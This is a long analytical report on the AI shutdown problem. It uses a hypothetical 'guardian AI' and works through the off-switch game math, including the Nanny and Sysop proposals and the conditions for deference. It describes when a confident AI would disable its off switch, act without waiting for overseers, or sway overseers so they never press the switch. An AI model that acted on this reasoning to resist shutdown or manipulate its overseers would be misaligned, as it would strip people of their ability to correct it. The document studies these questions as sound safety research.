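# Would a highly confident guardian AI accept being switched off? Off-switch games and utility indifference

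## What a guardian AI is and why its off switch matters

A guardian AI is a powerful AI system whose only job is to prevent catastrophes. It might watch for engineered diseases, sabotage of power grids or other AI systems running out of control, and it would be able to intervene. No one has built such a system, but writers on AI have proposed versions since at least 2001. A guardian's overseers are the humans with the authority to switch it off.

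Much of the time the off switch would hardly matter, because the guardian and its overseers would agree. The difficult case is when the guardian is nearly certain that a disaster is close, but the overseers think it is mistaken and move to shut it down. Giving way lets the disaster happen if the guardian is right, while refusing leaves a powerful machine running with nobody able to stop it if the guardian is wrong. AI researchers call the property of accepting shutdown and correction without resisting, manipulating or evading the people in charge corrigibility. Deference is the matching conduct in a single case, where the guardian proposes an action, leaves the off switch working and accepts the overseers' decision.

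### Goertzel's nanny and Yudkowsky's sysop

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a machine that would protect humanity from its own technology for a limited time. He reasoned that nobody can halt technical progress, that small groups will be able to do more and more damage with less and less money and skill, and that human institutions will not keep watch well enough. He also thought a protective machine would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely guide humanity through the Singularity, the transition that begins when technology produces intelligence greater than human intelligence, so he suggested building the protective machine first. His "AI Nanny" would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, control a huge force of robots, and keep the world stable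 while people worked on the harder problem.

Goertzel's design requires the AI Nanny to cede control of the world within 200 years, a number he admitted was arbitrary. It would hand control to a more intelligent AI rather than to people. If the hard problems were still unsolved after two centuries, he thought humanity might simply launch the Nanny again. His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), allows for a version that holds off the Singularity forever.

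Two of the Nanny's built-in goals might help people stop it sooner, but both depend on the machine's own judgement. The first is a strong inhibition against doing things that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance. The machine has to forecast what the majority would oppose, and if it is sure an attack is coming, it will presumably forecast that people would thank it for stepping in. The second is to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals. That doesn't cover overseers who think there is no attack, because they are disputing a fact rather than the meaning of the goals. The Nanny must also prevent the development of technologies that threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. On a literal reading, that includes an off switch added later, so this goal would give it a reason to resist one.

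When critics objected that the machine would not let its makers correct a badly specified goal, Goertzel called this a tough problem without a perfect solution. He replied only "Oops" when they asked what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw just after the launch and had no way to undo the mistake.

An older proposal goes further. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a design study for the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky (2001) imagined a superintelligent "Sysop" (short for system operator) that would serve as the operating system of the whole Solar System. It was meant to guard against two dangers. If every new superintelligence set up its own domain, sooner or later one would attack and absorb everyone without defences. And if defences became impregnable, a tyrant could torture countless minds behind them and nobody could get in to help. The Sysop would step in against both and otherwise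 stay out of sight. For example, a person could do anything with the matter they owned, but if they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, they would get an error message.

Yudkowsky did not say when the Sysop's role would end. He valued the role only for its predicted results, and he left it to the AI to decide whether there should be a Sysop at all. If the two dangers turned out to be unreal, he would have no reason to want one. In a 2008 blog post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he pictured a beneficial superintelligence setting up better rules for the world, fading into the background and finally "folding up and vanishing when it is no longer needed". He added that he must not program this in, because the designers of such a system should not impose their personal values on it.

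So one mandate ends on a schedule and the other ends, if at all, on the machine's own assessment, but neither ends because humans have changed their minds. Yudkowsky did describe something close to an off switch for AI systems at an earlier stage of development. A counter would track the improvements that a self-improving program makes to itself. If the program normally made 1,000 a day, it would stop improving itself after 50,000 without a check by the programmers, and would save its state and shut down at 51,000. He expected this to work only on programs too simple to notice it. A more mature system might find that something had switched it off for eight hours and treat this as a fault to repair. He argued that a safeguard on such a system lasts only if the system's own goals give it a reason to keep it.

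A guardian AI has a narrower job than the Nanny or the Sysop. It only prevents catastrophes, while the Nanny must also help abolish disease and scarcity, and the Sysop underlies an entire social order. The guardian also has overseers with an off switch. Yudkowsky's point about mature systems still applies, because the overseers can rely on the switch only if the guardian has a reason not to interfere with it.

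### The shutdown problem

Alan Turing mentioned in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep a machine subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Whether the machine would allow this depends on how it makes decisions, and most of the theory assumes that it maximises expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the machine's own standard. To find the expected utility of an action, the machine lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the utility of each by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total.

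If a robot's only goal is to bring its owner a cup of coffee, it can have a reason to disable its own off switch. Suppose a delivered cup has utility 10, no cup has utility 0, and there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way. If the robot leaves its switch alone, its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it can disable the switch without losing any utility, its expected utility is 10, so it disables the switch. This calculation doesn't involve a fear of death or a wish to survive. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Whatever an agent's goal is, it usually does worse at that goal when it is switched off.

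Goertzel answered an earlier version of this argument, made by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Goertzel held that a drive for resources and power belongs to systems that must compete with rivals of similar strength, and the Nanny would have no such rivals. That may remove some reasons for seeking power, but the coffee robot has no rivals either, and it still has a reason to resist being switched off because it could not then finish its task.

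The philosopher Elliott Thornley turned the argument into a theorem, which Thorstad (2026) examines at length in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent has a shutdown button that might be pressed. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it, and each choice changes only the probability of a press. Thornley assumes that the agent has orderly preferences (for instance, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), that it plans by working backwards from what it would do later, and that it cares about tampering with the button only for the consequences. Such an agent reliably tries to prevent the press whenever it prefers what it expects from staying on to what it expects from shutdown. If it has the opposite preference, it reliably tries to get the button pressed. The assumption about tampering is the easiest to question, because a designer might hope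 to build an agent that objects to tampering in itself.

Thorstad doubts that arguments of this kind support the alarm they have caused. Even if staying on would help an agent with one goal, it may not help with everything the agent cares about. The agent might also value human preferences and welfare, and these could outweigh the unfinished task. He adds that an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, would prevent a great many goals from being achieved, so an agent that saw its own actions leading to one would often have good reason to stop. Anyone who claims that dangerous agents will resist shutdown therefore needs to explain what those agents want and how strongly they want it.

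That account is easy to give for a guardian, because its designers wrote down its goal, which is to prevent catastrophes. If it came to believe that its own conduct was about to cause one, it would welcome being switched off, much as Thorstad suggests. But in this case it believes that a catastrophe will follow if it stops, so its care for human welfare, which favours shutdown in Thorstad's examples, counts against shutdown. A well-meant goal therefore doesn't ensure that the guardian will accept being switched off, and on this reasoning a guardian that cared more about human lives would have a stronger motive to keep running.

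Thorstad defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down on request in certain specified circumstances, does not try to prevent such requests in those circumstances, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last condition rules out a guardian that is easy to switch off because it is too timid to do anything useful. Limiting the requirement to specified circumstances leaves open the possibility that some requests should be refused, and Thorstad concentrates on cases in which the agent's own actions would lead to existential catastrophe. But a guardian and the people trying to switch it off disagree about whether they are in such a case. If the guardian had to accept shutdown only when its actions would be disastrous, it would still be the one judging whether that rule applied.

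### The running example

Suppose a guardian AI is watching for biological attacks. It concludes with probability 0.99 that someone is about to release an engineered pathogen being developed somewhere in a network of private laboratories. The guardian can close the whole network against the owners' will. Its overseers doubt that the threat is real and move to switch the guardian off.

With probability p = 0.99, the attack is real, and closing the laboratories stops it, for a gain of G. With probability 1 − p = 0.01, the alarm is false, and closing them means the guardian has used force against innocent people and wrecked useful research, a loss valued at −L. Shutdown has a value of 0 in both cases.

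| | Attack is real (0.99) | Alarm is false (0.01) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the laboratories | G | −L | 0.99G − 0.01L |
| Accept shutdown | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The utility of leaving the guardian off during a real attack is set to zero as a reference point, even though people die if nobody stops the pathogen. Choices depend on differences in utility, so each outcome can be measured against what would have happened had the guardian been off. G is then the full difference in utility between an attack that the guardian stops and one that goes ahead.

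Closing the laboratories has a higher expected utility than shutdown whenever 0.99G is more than 0.01L, which means whenever L is less than 99 times G. If a false alarm would do as much harm as a successful intervention does good (L = G), the guardian expects 0.98G from acting and zero from shutdown. It would prefer shutdown only if it judged needlessly closing some laboratories to be more than 99 times as bad as stopping a real attack is good.

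Reasonable overseers with the same values and evidence as the guardian can still want to switch it off, because they may have started with a different prior. A prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before seeing the evidence. Updating means revising that probability according to how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the guardian began with a prior of 1 in 10 that an attack was under way, or odds of 1 to 9. It then found a pattern of orders and messages that is 891 times more likely under a real attack than under a false alarm. Updating multiplies the odds by 891, giving 99 to 1, or a probability of 0.99. Overseers who began at 1 in 1,000 and gave the evidence the same strength would arrive at odds of 891 to 999, or a probability of about 0.47. With L = G, the guardian expects a large gain from closing the laboratories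 and the overseers expect a slight loss, even though both have updated correctly.

On these figures, the guardian behaves just as it would if it had no doubt that closing the laboratories was worth 0.98G. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that any agent that cannot learn more about what its actions are worth can replace its uncertainty with an average in this way. This changes if the agent can still learn. The overseers' move towards the switch is evidence that the table leaves out, and a guardian with some doubt left might have reason to wait for their verdict and abide by it.

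The off-switch game can be used to calculate whether uncertainty keeps this guardian deferential at p = 0.99. In this model, a robot chooses between acting at once, switching itself off and waiting for a human who may stop it. If uncertainty is too weak, utility indifference might work instead. When the overseers press the switch, this design gives the guardian as much utility as it expected to gain had they left the switch alone.

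## Calculating whether the guardian gains by accepting shutdown

### The three moves

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built the off-switch game to find out when a robot would have an incentive to leave its off switch working. The robot moves first and is considering a single action. It can act at once without consulting the human, or it can tell her what it proposes and wait for her to either press the off switch or let the action go ahead.

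U is the action's value to the human. Being off counts as 0, so the action is better than doing nothing if U is positive and does harm if U is negative. The robot's payoff is the human's utility, so the two players want the same thing, but the robot doesn't know U and has only beliefs about how likely each value is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models this uncertainty with an opening move by "Nature", which fixes U before the robot chooses.

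| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human does not press |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 0 | U |

In the off-switch game, the robot decides whether the human can switch it off. Hadfield-Menell explained on AXRP, a podcast about existential risk from AI, that he and his co-authors wanted to measure the incentive to bypass oversight, so the model had to include a way of bypassing it. This assumption suits a guardian that can close a network of laboratories by force.

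The human's behaviour enters the model as π(U), the probability that she lets an action of value U go ahead. If the robot waits, it gets U when she allows the action and 0 when she presses the switch, so the expected utility of waiting is E[π(U) × U], where E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The robot's best alternative is to act if E[U] is positive and to switch itself off if E[U] is negative. The incentive to defer, written Δ, is the difference:

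Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

A robot that maximises expected utility waits if Δ is positive and takes its best alternative if Δ is negative. If Δ is zero, the robot has no preference between them.

In the running example, U is G if the attack is real and −L if the alarm is false. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mostly discuss a robot that is unsure what the human wants, whereas the guardian is unsure about a fact. The same formula applies to both because it depends only on how good or bad the action would turn out to be. They also note that a robot that knows the human's preferences perfectly might still lack a fact the human has, and might choose an action the human knows to be disastrous.

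### Why waiting never loses when the human is rational

In this model, a rational human lets the action go ahead if U is zero or more and presses the switch if U is negative. This standard is much stricter than the everyday meaning of "rational", because she must know her own values and be right about any facts that determine whether the action would help.

Theorem 1 in the paper states that if the human is rational, Δ is never negative, whatever the robot believes. The theorem also states that Δ is positive if the robot gives some probability to the action being helpful and some to its being harmful. The proof compares waiting with each of the alternatives.

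The robot never does worse by waiting for the human's decision than by acting at once. If the action is helpful, the human allows it, and the robot gets U either way. If the action is harmful, she stops it, and the robot gets 0 instead of the negative U it would get by acting. The average advantage of waiting is therefore the probability of harm multiplied by the average size of the harm when it occurs.

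Waiting is better for the robot than switching off only when the action is helpful, because it then gets U instead of 0. If the action is harmful, the robot gets 0 either way. The average advantage of waiting over switching off is therefore the probability that the action helps multiplied by the average benefit when it does.

Since Δ compares waiting with the better of the two alternatives, it equals the smaller of the two advantages:

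Δ = min(Pr(U < 0) × average harm, Pr(U > 0) × average benefit)

Neither quantity can be negative, so neither can Δ. If helpful and harmful outcomes are both possible, both quantities are positive, and so is Δ.

The proof holds however likely or unlikely the harmful cases are, because waiting does at least as well as each alternative in every case and so cannot do worse on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say explicitly that the reasoning still holds if the robot is highly confident that its action is good.

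A guardian with rational overseers would therefore wait. If the attack is real, they let it close the laboratories and it gets G. If the alarm is false, they stop it and it gets 0. Waiting is worth 0.99G and acting at once is worth 0.99G − 0.01L, so Δ is 0.01L as long as acting is the better alternative to waiting. With L = G, the guardian expects 0.99G from waiting and 0.98G from acting. Although it is 99 per cent sure of the attack, it prefers to leave the switch working, because the overseers would press it only in the one case in a hundred where the guardian is wrong.

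The paper compares this result to a theorem about the value of information. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) sets out the version that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Suppose someone has to choose between several options and can look at some free evidence first. Looking makes no difference if the evidence wouldn't change her choice, and she expects to choose better if it would. Averaged over everything the evidence might show, looking first is therefore at least as good as choosing straight away. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the evidence, since it reveals whether U is positive or negative.

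Neth points out that Good's theorem needs strong assumptions. The person choosing must maximise expected utility, must be certain that she will update her beliefs correctly, and must lose nothing by gathering the evidence. He doubts that real AI systems would meet these conditions. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and designers might prefer agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Such agents sometimes avoid evidence because it might mislead them, even when they would lose nothing by gathering it.

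These objections weaken the analogy more than they weaken Theorem 1. The proof compares outcomes case by case and does not require the robot to update its beliefs. If the human presses a working switch, the robot stops whether or not it has updated. And an agent that gives the most weight to the worst case has a good reason to let a rational human remove the harmful outcomes. Neth's point about updating applies to a guardian that hears the overseers' verdict and then decides for itself what to do, a distinction he draws in a footnote.

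He also distinguishes deferring from learning. Someone who looks at evidence can still ignore it, but a robot that defers has given up the option of ignoring the human's decision. This doesn't matter if the human is rational, because the robot would never want to overrule her, but it does matter if she might be wrong.

### What certainty changes

Whether a robot defers in the off-switch game depends on the human as well as on the robot's uncertainty, but people often summarise the game by saying that a robot will defer only while it is uncertain. Stuart Russell comes close to this in a set of slides on the Future of Life Institute's website (2019), which makes two claims that each need a condition about the human. The first is that a robot with a given objective has an incentive to disable its off switch, and the second is that a robot with uncertainty about the objective "won't behave this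 way".

If the robot has no doubt, U is a single known number u. By Corollary 1 in the paper, waiting is then optimal if and only if the human is rational. This follows from the definition of Δ. With only one value of U, there is nothing to average over, so π is just the probability that she allows this particular action.

- If u is positive, the best alternative is to act, which is worth u. Waiting is worth πu, so Δ = πu − u = −(1 − π)u. This is negative unless π = 1, which means that she is certain to allow the action.
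- If u is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0. Waiting is again worth πu, so Δ = πu. This is negative unless π = 0, which means that she is certain to stop the action.

Equation 4 in the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has its two cases the wrong way round. As printed, it gives a Δ of zero or more for every value of u and every human, which would make waiting optimal even with a human who always chose wrongly. The corollary is still correct.

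A robot that is certain of its action neither gains nor loses by waiting for a human who is sure to decide correctly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* describes Δ as positive in this case, but the calculation gives zero. The robot has no reason to disable the switch or to protect it, and the model does not determine which it would do if neither reduced its payoff. A guardian with p = 1 would be in this position if its overseers were perfect. If there were a 5 per cent chance that they would wrongly stop it, waiting would be worth 0.95G and acting would be worth G, so it would act.

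Resistance therefore requires both a confident robot and a fallible human. Even a robot that is 99.99 per cent sure gains a little by waiting for a human who is always right, and a robot with serious doubts can still gain from advice that is usually good. The paper's abstract says that a robot which takes its objective for granted will want to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly says that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain what the human wants and knows she is irrational.

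### How the gain from waiting shrinks

By Theorem 1, the gain from waiting is never negative, but it can be very small. Neth illustrates this with an example from Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. If Rob books at once, the expected utility is the midpoint, 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that the hotel has positive value for Alice and she says yes, and the average value in those cases is 30. The expected utility of asking is therefore 0.6 × 30 = 18, so the gain Δ is 18 − 10 = 8.

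Now suppose that Rob is more confident and thinks that the value lies between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40. Alice will say yes with probability 0.9, and the average value if she does is 45, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, but Δ has fallen from 8 to 0.5. Δ is the chance that Alice would dislike the hotel multiplied by the average harm if she does. The chance has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1 and the harm from 20 to 5. Each is a quarter of its earlier value, so Δ falls to a sixteenth.

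Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the same pattern for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). The gain from waiting grows as the curve gets wider and shrinks as the mean moves away from zero. If the human is rational and the mean is k standard deviations above zero, Δ in standard deviations is φ(k) − k × Φ(−k), where φ(k) is the height of the standard bell curve at k and Φ(−k) is the probability of falling more than k standard deviations below the mean. The paper plots curves but does not list values, so the figures below were calculated from this formula for this report.

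| Mean of U, in standard deviations above zero | Probability that the action helps | Δ, in standard deviations | Δ as a share of the expected gain from acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.399 | (acting gains nothing) |
| 1 | 84.1% | 0.083 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 0.0085 | 0.42% |
| 3 | 99.87% | 0.0004 | 0.013% |

Between the top row and the bottom row, the incentive to defer falls by a factor of about 1,000.

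On the bell curve, the guardian's 99 per cent confidence corresponds to a mean of about 2.33 standard deviations, where Δ is about 0.15 per cent of the expected gain from acting. The guardian in the running example has a larger margin. With L = G, its Δ is 0.01G and its expected gain from acting is 0.98G, so Δ is about 1 per cent of that gain. The margin is larger because the guardian's mistakes are more harmful. Most of the harmful values on the bell curve are close to zero, so an error usually does little harm, but a false alarm by the guardian does as much harm as a successful intervention does good.

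The guardian's incentive to wait therefore depends on how bad a needless closure would be, as well as on its confidence. If needlessly closing the laboratories were ten times as bad as stopping an attack is good (L = 10G), Δ would be 0.1G even at p = 0.99, because acting would be worth 0.89G and waiting 0.99G. If L stayed equal to G while the guardian became more confident, Δ would shrink in proportion to the guardian's remaining doubt, to 0.001G at p = 0.999 and 0.0001G at p = 0.9999.

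In the model, the size of the margin doesn't affect what the guardian does, because an agent that maximises expected utility will take a gain of 0.0001G as readily as one of 0.4G. But the model assumes that the human is never wrong and that waiting loses no utility. Without these assumptions, the guardian will stop deferring if human error and delay together lose more expected utility than the margin. At p = 0.99 and L = G, a delay that lost more than 0.01G would be enough to make acting at once the better choice.

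### Why the press must carry information

Waiting is useful only if the human is more likely to stop a harmful action than a helpful one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this by replacing the human with a random event, such as lightning that might strike the robot and turn it off. Suppose the robot stays on with probability q, whatever the value of U. Then waiting is worth q × E[U]. If E[U] is positive, this is at most E[U], which the robot would get by acting. If E[U] is negative, it is at most zero, which the robot would get by switching itself off. So waiting never beats the better alternative, and it does equally well only if E[U] is zero or the outcome is certain to match the robot's best choice.

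If overseers decided by tossing a coin, the guardian in the running example would expect 0.49G from waiting and 0.98G from acting, because the coin would stop it as often in a real attack as in a false alarm. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, earlier work on utility indifference similarly treats the switch as going off for reasons unrelated to the value of the action. That work could therefore make a robot indifferent to the switch but could not make it want to keep the switch. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described the incentive in the off-switch game as the product of the robot's doubt about whether its action is good and a correlation between the switch being pressed and the action being bad.

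Even careful overseers in the running example can fail to supply this correlation. With L = G, they expect a slight loss from closing the laboratories because their prior is lower, so they press the switch. If they have no other evidence, they would press it in both a real attack and a false alarm, and the guardian could not learn from the press which one it was facing. Waiting would then be worth 0, and Δ would be −0.98G.

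These overseers reason correctly from their prior, but they are not rational in the sense Theorem 1 requires, because their decision does not depend on whether the attack is real. To give the guardian a reason to wait, they would need to gather evidence about whether it is real before deciding, for instance by sending inspectors into the laboratories. The guardian would also have to believe that the inspectors were reliable enough to be worth waiting for.

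## Allowing for human error and existential stakes

Theorem 1 assumes that the human never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a case in which no one would want a machine to assume this. A self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board, and they think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The car is nearly certain that it should drive safely to the school. Something could be wrong with its driving, but a toddler would hardly understand the problem, let alone respond sensibly, so the car would learn almost nothing from a press. They add that this argument rests on the child's limited reasoning and clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

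### A human who errs less when more is at stake

Most people fall somewhere between the toddler and the perfectly rational human. To model them, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a noisily rational human, who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. She lets an action of value U go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

The noise parameter β has the same units as utility. If an action is worth 1β to her, she allows it 73 per cent of the time. At 3β she allows it 95 per cent of the time, and at 5β more than 99 per cent. She stops equally harmful actions at the same rates. Her choice becomes rational as β approaches zero and a coin toss as β grows without limit.

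Theorem 2 in their paper gives the incentive to defer when the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation):

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

C is the event that the human corrects the robot by overriding the choice it would have made alone. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, so a correction means pressing the switch. The product |μ| × Pr(C) is the robot's expected loss if corrections came at random.

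The other term measures what the robot gains because the human's corrections are not random. π′ is the slope of π, or how much more likely the human is to allow an action when its value rises slightly. E[π′] is the average slope over the values the robot thinks possible, and serves as a loose measure of the human's rationality. It is multiplied by σ² because a responsive human is useful to the robot only when the robot is uncertain about the action's value.

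The proof uses a standard fact about bell curves. For any smooth function f, the average of U × f(U) equals μ times the average of f, plus σ² times the average slope of f. With π in place of f, waiting is worth μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. If μ is positive, acting at once is worth μ, so the gain from waiting is σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that she presses the switch.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two terms determine Δ. Suppose the car values driving on at 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and the toddler's β is 10. The gain from her responsiveness is about 0.08 and the loss from random correction is about 2.71, so Δ is about −2.6 and the car should keep driving. If an attentive adult with a β of 1 takes the toddler's place, Δ is still slightly negative, at about −0.002, because the car is so confident. If the car's standard deviation also rises to 10,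 the gain is 2.42 and the loss is 1.63, so Δ is about 0.8 and the car should let the adult decide.

For a noisily rational human, E[π′] equals the average of π(1 − π), divided by β. That average is small if her choice is easy to predict, because a human who will almost certainly press the switch gives the robot little information by pressing it. If she is very noisy, dividing by β reduces the incentive further.

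*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* uses a similar kind of noise but adds a stage in which the robot learns. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message to a player without it. Here the message is a set of the human's choices between pairs of options, such as two risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her utility function from these choices, then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. Random noise affects how she values each option, so she is more likely to confuse two options when their values are close.

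If the human is rational or the robot has no uncertainty, the results match those of the original game. If the human is noisy and the robot is uncertain, whether the robot defers depends on the amounts of noise and uncertainty. Suppose being off is worth a known 0. By the paper's formula, a robot that is 84 per cent sure its action helps will defer if the noise in the human's comparison of acting with being off is below about 0.88 times the standard deviation of the robot's belief about the action's value. At 99 per cent, the limit falls to about 0.41 times.

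The paper also reports 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only a single best estimate of the human's utility, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. The simulations confirm the algebra, but the same model generated their noisy humans, so they are not evidence about how real people make mistakes. If consulting the human reduces utility even slightly, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human, because the reduction breaks the tie between acting and waiting.

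### The guardian's condition for deferring

A bell curve doesn't suit the guardian's beliefs, because closing the laboratories has only two possible values, G and −L. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* allows any beliefs about U. In its model, the human picks the better of her two options with some probability and otherwise picks the worse. Someone who picks the worse option behaves as if she wanted to minimise her own utility, so the paper treats a fallible human as a rational player whose goals Nature sometimes reverses. The robot doesn't know whether the human shares its goal or wants the opposite.

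*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* objects that it is counterintuitive for a human to minimise her own utility, and that the robot in this version never learns what she prefers. The first objection doesn't affect the arithmetic, because when there are only two options, every mistake means picking the worse one, whatever caused it.

In this treatment the robot's decision depends on five numbers: the probability that the action helps (p for the guardian), its average benefit if it does (G), its average harm if it doesn't (L), and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case. If m is the chance that the overseers stop a justified action and n is the chance that they allow an unjustified one, they decide correctly with probability 1 − m when the attack is real and 1 − n when the alarm is false.

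The paper misprints its formula for the value of waiting and its test for acting at once. As printed, no robot could ever pass the test for acting, however bad the human's judgement. The proofs contain the right quantities, and for the guardian they give:

- Acting at once is worth pG − (1 − p)L.
- Waiting is worth p(1 − m)G − (1 − p)nL.

As long as acting has a positive expected value, subtracting the first from the second gives the incentive to defer:

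Δ = (1 − p)(1 − n)L − p × m × G

The guardian therefore defers if p × m × G is less than (1 − p)(1 − n)L. The left side is its expected loss from the overseers stopping it during a real attack. The right side is the harm it expects them to prevent by stopping it during a false alarm.

With p = 0.99, G = L and overseers who never allow an unjustified closure (n = 0), the guardian defers only if m is below about 1 per cent. If the overseers rely on inspectors who miss 5 per cent of real attacks, then m = 0.05 and Δ is about −0.04G, so the guardian closes the laboratories without waiting.

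A rise of one percentage point in m, the rate of wrongful stops, lowers Δ by 0.0099G, while the same rise in n, the rate of wrongful permissions, lowers it by only 0.0001L. When G = L, the first effect is 99 times as large because the guardian thinks a real attack is 99 times as likely as a false alarm. It is therefore most willing to defer to overseers who rarely use the switch. If they let every action through, m = 0 and n = 1, and the guardian is indifferent between waiting and acting. The guardian might therefore leave its switch enabled only because it expects nobody to press it.

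Small changes in m near the limit also reverse the result. The guardian defers if m is 0.9 per cent but not if it is 1.1 per cent. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* reaches a similar conclusion about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, a robot tries to satisfy human preferences that it has to learn. The paper relaxes the assumptions that the game is played once, that the human is rational and that her feedback is free, and finds that minor changes can make the robot resist correction. It suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

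The off-switch game gives a guardian only one way round its overseers, so it is harder to say what it would do if they failed the condition. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers an agent that sees no corrective value in being overridden. Such an agent would treat the chance of a veto only as an obstacle to its goal, and might reduce that obstacle by removing the people who hold the veto, influencing them or making itself indispensable. A guardian that cares about human welfare has reason not to harm its overseers, but it could still try to change their opinions. Persuading them never to press would lower m just as surely as better inspections, without making their judgement more accurate. Clark accepts that an agent with real doubt about its objective would prefer to defer if the human is reliable enough.

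### Misleading answers and the right to ignore them

Neth applies the same reasoning to the more confident Rob, who puts the hotel's value to Alice between −10 and 90. He supposes that, with a small probability ε, Alice's answer is the opposite of what she prefers. If ε is above about 1.2 per cent, Rob maximises expected utility by booking without asking.

The guardian's condition gives the same figure. For Rob, p = 0.9, G is the average benefit of 45, L is the average harm of 5, and m and n both equal ε. Rob defers if 0.9 × ε × 45 is less than 0.1 × (1 − ε) × 5, which simplifies to 41ε < 0.5. The limit on ε is therefore 0.5/41, or about 1.22 per cent.

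Alice's answer might mislead Rob because he mishears it, or because she lies or deceives herself about what she wants. Neth thinks lying and self-deception are harder to fix than a bad microphone. He also mentions strategic lies. In the signalling game, an overseer gains nothing by lying, because the robot is trying to maximise the overseer's utility. This result is less reassuring for a guardian, whose overseers may disagree among themselves and may not believe that its goals match theirs.

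Neth argues against trying to restore deference by building a robot that assumes people never give misleading answers. He says an AI system needs an accurate model of human psychology for many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, and that designers are unlikely to trust a seriously handicapped system with important work. He can also construct a similar example for any error rate above zero by making Rob more confident. For the guardian with G = L and equal rates of both mistakes, the condition reduces to ε < 1 − p, so it defers only if the overseers make mistakes less often than it expects to make them itself.

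The example also illustrates Neth's distinction between deferring and learning. Suppose ε is 2 per cent. Booking at once is worth 40 and deferring is worth about 39.7, so Rob won't defer. But if Rob could hear Alice's answer and still choose for itself, that would also be worth 40, so Rob would lose nothing by listening. If she said no, Rob would conclude that there was an 84 per cent chance she disliked the hotel. It would still book, because the 16 per cent chance of a large benefit outweighs the 84 per cent chance of a small harm, giving the hotel an expected value of about 2.8.

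The option to ignore Alice's answer is therefore worth about 0.3, and Rob would give it up by deferring. The theorem about the value of information gives Rob a reason to listen to Alice but not to obey her. Neth calls this "cold comfort", since a robot that listens and then carries out its original plan is no easier to stop.

The guardian's condition also means that deferring beats acting exactly when a press would persuade the guardian that closing the laboratories is a mistake. It therefore accepts only the shutdowns it expects to agree with once they happen. Before the press, its odds on a real attack are 99 to 1. A press multiplies those odds by m/(1 − n), the chance of a press in a real attack divided by the chance of one in a false alarm. With G = L, the guardian comes to favour shutdown only if the new odds are below 1 to 1, so a press must be more than 99 times as likely in a false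 alarm as in a real attack.

Neth considers the reply that a robot should not defer to people who are likely to be wrong. He grants that Rob's reasoning can look acceptable if its prior is reasonable. But he borrows a higher-stakes case from Russell, in which Rob has a plan to stop climate change that will permanently turn the sky orange. Rob is quite confident that people would accept the trade-off and thinks their answer might be misleading, so it goes ahead without asking. Neth argues that even a rare failure of this kind could be irreversible, and he sees no good reason to assume that such failures would be rare.

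### What existential stakes change

Suppose the pathogen could kill everyone rather than thousands of people. G becomes far larger, but how this affects the guardian depends on what happens to L and the overseers' error rates.

If the error rates are fixed, multiplying G and L by the same number changes nothing about the decision. Both sides of the condition grow by that factor, so Δ becomes larger or smaller in absolute terms but keeps its sign. The largest rate of wrongful stops that the guardian will tolerate depends only on its confidence and on the ratio of L to G. With n = 0, that rate is (1 − p)/p × L/G:

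| Guardian's confidence | G = 100L | G = L | L = 10G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.999 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

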